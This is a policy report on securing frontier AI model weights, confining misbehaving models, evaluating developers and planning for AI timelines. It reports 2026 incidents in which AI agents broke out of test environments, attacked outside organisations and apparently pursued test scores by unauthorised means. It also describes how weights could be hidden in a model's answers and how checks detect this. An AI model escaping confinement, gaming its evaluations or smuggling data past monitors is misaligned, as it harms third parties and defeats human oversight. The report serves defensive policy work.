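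Employees would belong to one of five tiers. Those in the top tier would complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, be interviewed, and accept close monitoring and restrictions on what they do after leaving. Two people would have to approve any sensitive operation on the weights. These rules would reduce the number of people who can work on the best models, and the draft leaves open how to screen people who are not US citizens. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against a leading state. They think developers may need government help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law.

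The draft also requires developers to vet suppliers, inspect hardware and test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. Data from outside would stay in a separate area until software had screened it and people had reviewed anything suspicious, because an attacker could plant text that corrupts the model in training. Researchers could no longer use a dataset as soon as they downloaded it. Thiergart and colleagues say even the best available screening doesn't work against sophisticated attackers. Government could help with hardware by giving developers access to its trusted chip suppliers and to stronger encryption devices than private companies can normally buy.

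### Limiting how fast data can leave

Model weights have one natural defence, which is their size. If a file contains S bytes and the connection carries B bits per second, copying the file takes

t = 8 × S / B

seconds, because each byte has eight bits. The table applies this to a file of one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes.

| Outgoing connection | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
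| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A thief could copy the weights out at 10 gigabits per second before anyone had read the first alarm, but at 1 megabit per second the theft would have to go unnoticed for three months. The draft standard would use hardware to cap the transfer rate, so that the cap holds even if attackers control all the software in the enclave. It doesn't set a figure because the right cap depends on the size of the model and how long the developer needs to notice a theft.

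A cap of 1 megabit per second still leaves room for a lot of research. At four characters per token, it allows about 31,000 tokens of plain text per second, enough for some 600 agents writing 50 tokens per second each. The developer can save capacity by keeping the models' long chains of reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the conclusions. But a public service that sends out a terabyte of text a day needs about 93 megabits per second, and a thief using all that capacity could copy the weights in a day. RAND's experts disagreed about caps for this reason. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would do little harm to legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it.

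The developer should apply the cap to the combined connections of every copy of the model, and base it on the size of the smallest useful version. If ten enclaves each have their own 1-megabit-per-second connection, a thief could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in about nine days. A thief who accepted a compressed copy a quarter of the size would need only 23 days from a single enclave.

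### Finding weights hidden in a model's answers

A company that sells access to its model can't cut the connection to its customers. An attacker who controlled the company's servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers and have an accomplice collect them as a customer. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tested a way to detect this:

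1. A trusted system records each question, each answer, and the seed, which is the number that determined the model's random choices.
2. It picks some of these records at random, without letting the servers know which.
3. A separate, isolated computer runs the recorded question and answer through a trusted copy of the model with the same seed.
4. It calculates how likely an honest server was to choose each token in the answer, and flags tokens that are too unlikely.

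With the same seed, an honest model nearly always chooses the same token. Tiny rounding differences between runs can change the choice, but in these experiments more than one token was possible at only about 2 per cent of positions. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can hide information only in those choices. If the checker would accept n different tokens at a position, the attacker can hide at most log₂ n bits there, which is one bit for two tokens and none for a single token. Without any check, a model with a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens could hide up to 17 bits in every token.

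Rinberg and colleagues had four open-weight models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters each, answer 500 questions from real chatbot conversations. For the largest model, the check reduced the information an attacker could send out to less than 0.5 per cent of what the traffic could otherwise carry. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. Checking an answer also takes less computer time than generating it, because the computer can process a finished answer all at once instead of producing it token by token.

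The rate of false alarms is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues put it below 1 per cent in one place and at 0.01 per cent in another. In a sample of 10 million honest tokens, the first rate would produce up to 100,000 false alarms and the second about 1,000. At either rate, the security team needs to look for patterns across many tokens, and the paper leaves the method to each company.

The results also depend on the attacker being unable to reach the checking computer or the records and having no other way to get data out. The experiments used much smaller models than the leading developers run. Rinberg and colleagues present the method as a step from SL3 to SL4 and groundwork for SL5. A developer could adopt it sooner than most of the draft standard because it requires no new buildings or chips. It also finds ordinary faults in the service, which gives companies a commercial reason to run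 it.

### Confining the model itself

A model that acts against its developer's wishes is an insider threat. It might try to copy its own weights to another computer, which the measures against spies would also hinder. But most of the harm an agent could do doesn't require moving a terabyte of data. An attack on another company's network may need only a few thousand bytes of commands, which a connection capped at 1 megabit per second could send in a fraction of a second. Confinement therefore depends on what an agent can connect to, which tools it can use, and who monitors it. Under the draft standard, a model's experiments would run in closed environments with limited privileges, but measures designed specifically for misbehaving models are left to a later version.

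In 2026, AI developers' own agents repeatedly reached systems outside the companies running them. The most serious known case is the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during an OpenAI test of hacking skill. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

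According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, dating back to April, that staff had set up wrongly. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

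None of this shows that escape was the models' goal, though the motive made little difference to the organisations they broke into. METR's finding suggests that the agents pursued a good score by means nobody had authorised, and Anthropic's cases began with human mistakes.

A test of hacking skill is dangerous if the model can reach real targets, though regulators usually treat testing as a safeguard. A law could require the developer to have an independent team try to break out of the test environment before any capable agent is placed in it. The team should test many agents together, since agents that are harmless alone may cooperate. The same rule should cover training whenever the model can use tools, because the September incident happened before the model was finished.

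New York will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. If the 72 hours begin only when the developer learns of an incident, a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time than one that monitors them well. Anthropic disclosed its breaches about three months after the earliest one. A legislature could address this problem by also requiring developers to record all outgoing connections from tests and training and to review them within days.

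### What governments can require or provide

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect them adequately, but it doesn't specify which attackers they must be able to stop. A law could use RAND's security levels to do this. However, RAND didn't write them as a legal standard, and a company could implement every measure RAND lists and still have weights that are easy to steal. It would be better to test whether a skilled team with, for example, the resources of an SL3 attacker can steal the weights. The law would have to apply from the start of training, because a thief can copy a model before it is finished.

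Someone independent has to assess a company's security. Under the draft standard, a company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether that gives real assurance. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance and specifications for the most demanding kind of simulated attack second in cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers work for a firm that sells such tests, but without testers, a security law would rely on companies' own claims about their security.

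A company whose weights are stolen bears only part of the damage, so it will tend to spend less on security than the public would want. A government could require SL3 for any model with a dangerous ability that no public model has, and set a deadline for SL4. It cannot sensibly demand SL5 today, since no developer could comply, but it could help pay in advance for the parts of SL5 that take longest.

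Governments can offer information as well as money. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked the sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Intelligence agencies may know which developer a foreign state has targeted before the developer does. Joint investment by governments and companies ranked sixth in importance. Two of the technical priorities, confidential computing (ranked fourth) and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights (ranked eighth), also need chipmakers to cooperate. Confidential computing keeps weights protected inside the chip while it works. A government could give manufacturers a reason to build both features by asking for them when it buys chips for its own data centres.

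In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security also introduced an export control on model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to JD Supra, companies would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights anywhere in the world if its training took 10^26 operations or more. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the control exempted open-weight models, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Companies were due to comply by 15 May 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal two days before that deadline.

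Such an export control governs only transfers that a company makes openly, so it doesn't stop theft. Its main use would have been to set security conditions for weights that American companies keep in foreign data centres. The exemption for weaker models was sensible, but with open-weight models four to eight months behind, most closed models would have dropped out of the control within a year. A security law that applies to weights wherever the company stores them would achieve much the same, and it would also cover copies in the United States, which are equally valuable to thieves.

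### Whether strong security is worth its cost

Critics of strict security say that it slows research, and the measures in the draft standard almost certainly would, though no one knows by how much. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity most. As a rough calculation, suppose a country's developers are six months ahead of a rival, and strict security slows their research by 10 per cent. Over a year they lose 1.2 months of progress, while a theft could erase their whole lead. If the lead is all that matters, the security is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of theft that year by more than 20 percentage points. If it slows research by 30 per cent, it has to cut the chance by more than 60 points, which few measures could reliably do.

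The calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, and counting it would favour more security. It also assumes that speed is good. A government that worries about losing control of AI may not mind if research slows down, provided its rivals don't overtake it. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to full security within six months of deciding to, so that they take on the heaviest burdens only when a model justifies them.

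Strong security can also concentrate power. Few companies can afford isolated buildings and custom chips. Inside those companies, a small group would control the most capable models in secret, and employees who had signed strict agreements might be afraid to report abuse. If the state vets the staff, it also gains influence over who may work on AI. But some of the same security rules can limit this power. If every sensitive operation needs two people's approval, and the rule applies to everyone, it restrains the chief executive too. Regulators and outside researchers can test a model inside the enclave without taking a copy. A government that pays for security should insist on such access and on a protected way for employees to report abuse to it.

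The last objection is that security is pointless if rivals can distil a model or catch up within months. This is true of models only slightly better than what anyone can download, and developers shouldn't spend much on guarding those. But a thief can also take a model that the company uses only internally, which nobody outside could distil. A few months' delay also helps if defenders use it to repair software.

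Rivals can also catch up by stealing the methods that make AI systems better. Such a method may fit in a few lines of code or a brief conversation, so a cap on outgoing data does not protect it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing knowledge so that few people know a whole method. Protecting methods from the most capable states could mean isolated offices and limits on travel, remote work and communication, which would restrict ordinary research even more than guarding the weights does.

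How much of this a government should ask for depends on which attackers it fears. A terrorist group that learned a secret training method would still need hundreds or thousands of chips to use it, so securing the weights removes most of the danger from such groups. A rival state with its own chips and engineers could use the method to train a similar model, so a government that protects the weights but not the methods should expect to delay that state by months rather than years.

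## How governments learn what AI systems and developers can do

A government that sets security levels, training thresholds or release rules needs to know how much compute each leading developer uses for training, what its models can do, how well it protects them, and how much of its research is now done by AI systems. Most of this information comes from the developers themselves.

| Quantity | Who measures it today | How | How far to trust it |
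|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers; Epoch AI makes outside estimates | Chip-hours, or model size and amount of training text | Fairly accurate if the developer is honest, but nobody independent checks |
| Model capabilities | Developers, METR, public institutes | Timed tasks, question sets, simulated attacks | A success proves an ability; a failure proves little |
| Security in place | Developers, sometimes with hired testers | Lists of controls, simulated break-ins | Poor, because little independent evidence is public |
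| Share of AI research done by AI | Developers | Counts of code, ratings of tasks | Poor, because each company chooses its own definition |

### Checking compute and security

Outsiders rarely see exact compute figures. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic describes information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, and offers evaluators deep access to the company's information instead of publishing it.

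A regulator can still compare a company's reported training compute with the number of chips it has. At 40 per cent efficiency, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If a company with that many chips reports that its largest training run in the period used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the run accounts for only a sixth of the capacity. The gap doesn't prove that the company lied, because the rest may have gone to experiments and customers, but the regulator can ask how the company used it.

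No similar comparison exists for security, so a regulator has to send in testers or take the company's word.

### Where capability tests run out

METR publishes one of the best-known measures of what AI agents can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance that the model completes a task, t is how long the task takes a person, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

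By May, METR could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above that length were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. If a model completes eight of ten very long tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent, so its horizon might be slightly shorter than those tasks or many times longer. Regulators could not use this measure to apply a law that imposed duties at a horizon of 24 hours.

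Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Timing three people on each of 50 week-long tasks would take about 6,000 hours, or more than three years of one person's work. Governments could pay for this, but they would have to keep paying for new tasks as models improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that models reach top scores within months on tests meant to stay difficult for years.

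Models can also do well on a test because developers trained them on its questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes how the company Scale AI and the US government's testing centre tried to avoid this with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions withheld from developers. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent. The models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway, so the test gives some evidence about safeguards as well as knowledge. It doesn't show whether a person could carry out the chemistry. Scale is also an awkward partner for a regulator, because Meta, which develops leading models, bought 49 per cent of it in 2025.

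### How much AI research AI does

Governments want to know how much of a developer's AI research is done by its own models, because a developer whose models do most of it could improve them much faster than regulators expect. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic defined the scale and used its own models to make the ratings.

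The company also says that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of its code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people now can't review the code as fast as Claude produces it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the time that part used to take and s is how many times faster it has become. If writing code took 40 per cent of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole speeds up only about 1.6 times. Even instant code would raise this only to 1.7. A very high share of AI-written code is therefore compatible with a modest gain, and Anthropic's own August estimate was modest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster because of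 AI, but not yet twice as fast.

Other evidence also suggests that AI is better at engineering than at research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. Two projects are a small sample, and newer models may do better. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully at OpenAI still needed human intervention. These findings are consistent with the 26 per cent figure, since an agent can lead many routine tasks and still fail at judging which results are worth having.

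People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since, but this misjudgement is a good reason to distrust surveys in which staff estimate their own speedup.

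A regulator could get a better figure without doing the research itself. It could write one definition for all companies, draw a random sample of tasks from their records, and have outside specialists judge who led each one. With 400 tasks, the specialists could estimate a share of 26 per cent to within about 4 percentage points. The regulator should also ask how long comparable projects take from start to finish, because the danger comes from the speed of progress, which a share of tasks shows only indirectly.

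### Public testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to models. It could run its cyber tests because developers chose to give it access. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), also relies on voluntary agreements. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

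CAISSI also has no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Closer contact with the president could bring the centre more money and attention. It could also lead staff to soften a finding that embarrasses a favoured company, and outsiders could not notice this unless the centre published its findings.

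In June 2026, the American government gave its security agencies a larger role through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order asks developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly creates no requirement for a licence or advance approval.

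Thirty days is enough for many automated tests but too short for a trial like the eight-week laboratory trial of novices. The order's test also covers only cyber abilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government finalised the wider testing framework in August but had not published it by September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it.

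Keeping the test questions secret is sensible because it prevents developers from training models to pass, but secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they don't depend on AI developers for funding.

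### Powers to demand information

European officials have much stronger powers on paper. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer of general-purpose models to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

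The Commission still has to know what to ask for, because a request for "all evaluations of cyber capability" will miss a result that the company filed under another name. Its powers also apply to models on the European market, so they are a weak way to learn about a model that a company uses only internally in California.

American states rely more on publication. California requires the largest developers to state to what extent outside evaluators helped assess a model, but it doesn't require an audit, so a developer that used no evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's law will create an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the leading companies. It can compel them to produce documents and testimony, but its job is to protect consumers and competition, so it may never ask about bioweapons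 or loss of control.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to control and monitor its models during training and use, have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the controls work, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

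The accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will work out standards among themselves. In December they agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report. The auditors may therefore start work before there are agreed standards to audit against. The board committees aim to hold their first reviews by the same January date.

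The accord has value if the auditors' findings become public or at least reach the government. ABC News reports that by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The president's Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group announced in October, could do that. It has told companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*) and must deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities early in 2027.

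On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices that define what companies should report, which The National Law Review summarises in *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The practices also cover near-misses, which could reveal a weakness before it does damage. But if an outsider tricks an agent with planted text, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so a government that counted only control incidents would miss some serious attacks. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the reports should go to CAISSI and the NSA. Congress could make these reports compulsory, using the same definitions but adding hijacked agents.

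### Evaluators inside companies

Tests shortly before release come too late to prevent harm that a model does during development, as in the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that such tests miss weaknesses in a company's procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every copy of the model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It would benefit if companies agreed, because it hopes to do this work itself, but the attack supports its argument.

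Anthropic began giving METR employee-level access in October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block their findings, but it may ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

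Six people can't read everything a large developer produces. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. They would do better to choose a few questions, such as whether monitoring covers all internal agents, and pick records at random instead of relying on what colleagues offer them.

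Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, to do the work. Several evaluators have signed an open letter against such commercial ties. Each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year, 20 times CAISSI's budget.

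OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic. No law requires OpenAI to provide that access, so nobody can enforce the pledge.

### Employees who speak to outsiders

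Embedded evaluators need staff to talk to them frankly. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says it remains committed to working with outside assessors. Whoever is right, employees who believe the two men will be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

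California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over them or over the problem. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, but legislators could add regulator-approved evaluators to the list. They could also protect engineers and contractors who don't work on safety, since these workers may be the first to see an agent misbehave. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

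### Who should choose and pay the evaluators

Governments currently rely on AI companies for data, access to models and many of the people who understand those models. Officials who hope to work for a developer later may hesitate to offend it. Company experts can also shape rules in their employers' favour. Reuel and colleagues warned in 2024 that poorly designed disclosure and approval rules could protect large developers from smaller competitors.

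A government without access to AI developers would often measure the wrong things. It could test released models thoroughly and still miss an agent that escapes during training. Outside evidence, such as chip counts and tests of open-weight models, can expose a false report but can't replace access.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, where examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't dismiss them. Industry funding is acceptable on those terms, and American national banks do pay fees to their regulator. It becomes dangerous when a company can choose its examiner. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from lenders that could switch to another regulator, and Congress abolished it after the 2008 financial crisis.

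A legislature could therefore require developers above a compute threshold to admit evaluators whom a regulator selects, and fund the evaluators through a levy on those developers. The evaluators would publish their findings with narrow redactions and give the regulator the full version. Barring evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after examining it would make them more independent but harder to recruit, so the regulator would have to pay them well. The regulator would also need enough technical staff to notice when an evaluator has missed something.

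## Choosing measures when lead times are long and forecasts disagree

Experts' forecasts of when AI systems will be able to take over AI research or most professional work range from 2027 to after 2050. Some safeguards that governments might want by the time such systems exist would take until 2034 to build. A safeguard's lead time is the time from the decision to build it until it works at the scale needed, so a government has to decide to build it at least that long before the danger arrives.

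### Lead times

On-chip meters and licences take the longest. Ansari cites an estimate that they need five and a half to eight years, including about four years to spread to enough data centres. By that estimate, work begun now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Meters on chips would spread slowly because only new chips would have them. If the world's AI compute kept growing 4.1 times a year, as Kumar and Manning projected, chips with meters would supply 76 per cent of the total after one year of production and 94 per cent after two. But the older chips would still work. There are about 20 million of them today, and a treaty against secret training would have to account for them until they wore out.

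Governments can impose a chip design on the whole world only while a few firms in friendly countries make the advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this period will end in about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. Both dates are rough judgements, but they leave little or no time to spare.

Thiergart and colleagues aim for SL5, the highest level of security for model weights, by 2028 or 2029, with a switch to full security within six months of a decision. Most other measures are quicker. The federal rules on DNA orders take full effect in October 2027, and basic location checks on exported chips could start by December 2027 if the Chip Security Act becomes law this month. Within months, a legislature could require developers to report incidents.

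### When forecasters expect automated AI research

The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and to data on its unreleased models. They concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

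Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it may overstate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The term means a system that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could not use both. Lifland's own median had been about 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

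The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times this year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group reported that Brendan Halstead gave only a 60 per cent chance of reaching that milestone by January 2030. Even the group's most aggressive forecast at the time gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers from METR's report. A surprise that large is a good reason to revise a forecast, but also a reason to doubt the model behind it.

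Ramez Naam, a technology writer, disputes how much the acceleration means. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and he cites economists who attribute much of the faster progress to higher spending. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but spending also pays for researchers and experiments, so both findings could be true.

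Naam's better evidence comes from records of real work inside two companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, AI completed research tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on test scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. If task length doubled every four months, OpenAI would close its gap in about 20 months, which would make little difference to a policy with an eight-year lead time. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October, and whether that continues matters more to such a policy than the present gap. An 80 per cent success rate is also a strict test, since a researcher who can check results quickly may gain a lot from an agent that fails half the time.

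The table compares four dates. The last comes from a survey the Forecasting Research Institute conducted in April and May 2026 and published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Source | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researcher better than any human team without AI | Probably 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target |
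| METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) | AI does 99 per cent of AI research and development | About 2032 | A simple model with eight parameters |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | Assumes it happens before 2100 |

The experts' event is much harder to reach than an automated researcher. Their median of 2050 also assumes that the event happens this century, which they gave only an 80 per cent chance, so without that assumption the median would be later. They answered before METR's study appeared, and the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. OpenAI, which has an interest in sounding successful, said in November that it was "making strong progress" towards its target, according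 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Forecasts can also differ by decades because of a single assumption. METR found that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's earlier model could move the date for automated programming from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether each doubling in the length of tasks that AI can do takes less time than the one before. For example, if AI can now do 16-hour tasks and every doubling takes four months, it will reach tasks of 1,000 working years in about 68 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, it will need only 33 months. Researchers can't reliably distinguish these two trends with a few years of data.

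Extreme forecasts are a minority view. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance that a disaster will kill very many people within six months. The article reports that most people who share such fears think the worst risks are more likely a few years away.

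### Planning for an early and a late arrival

Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it fails either of two tests: it must work if superintelligence arrives in 2027, and it must have a fallback if superintelligence does not arrive by the end of that year. The table applies both tests to measures started now, using early 2028 and 2050 as the two dates.

| Measure | Could work from | If automated research arrives in early 2028 | If it arrives around 2050 |
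|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, monitoring of agents, evaluators inside developers | 2027 | In time | Useful throughout, at a modest yearly cost |
| DNA order screening | October 2027 for federally funded buyers | In time, with gaps | Useful whatever AI can do |
| Location checks and chip registers | Late 2027 | Just in time | Useful for export controls |
| SL5 security | 2028 or 2029 | Probably too late for the first such systems | In time, but equipment will need replacing |
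| On-chip meters and licences | 2032 to 2034 | More than four years late | In time, if governments can still impose the design |
| Agreed ban on large training runs | When states agree and can inspect | In time only with an agreement in 2027 | Two decades of lost benefits |

The measures in the top three rows are worth starting under either forecast, as are faster software updates, since criminals already use AI, and more vaccine capacity, since natural outbreaks will happen anyway. A government that takes the early date seriously should put most of its effort in 2027 into measures that can work that year. It could, for example, give a regulator the power to stop a particular training run and rehearse using that power. Developers that can't reach SL5 in time can still cap outgoing data and give fewer people access to the weights.

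On-chip meters are a special case because the deadline for starting work on them comes from the chip industry. Even if the danger arrived in 2050, a government that waited until 2042 to start an eight-year programme would probably have lost the power to impose the design by then. To have meters in wide use by 2036, Ansari's optimistic date, it would have to start by 2028 if development is slow and by mid-2030 if it is fast. A government can therefore decide to fund the work without settling when dangerous AI will arrive.

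Starting development early costs little compared with restricting AI early. Suppose it costs $800 million to design a meter and pay experts to attack it, and there is only a 5 per cent chance that states will want a treaty that needs it. The spending is still worthwhile if such a treaty would prevent more than $16 billion of damage, a small sum compared with the cost of a catastrophe. The government could postpone installation, the expensive and intrusive part, until it had a reason to use the meters. By then the remaining lead time would be about four years instead of up to eight.

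A ban on large training runs has no first stage with such small drawbacks. It delays useful medicines and tools from its first day, even if the danger is distant.

### Building the capacity to halt development

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that governments should build the capacity to halt AI development together before they decide whether to use it. The three work at MIRI, which thinks that AI systems much more capable than people would probably escape control. They assume that such systems will need large numbers of chips, and that governments can find those chips and switch them off.

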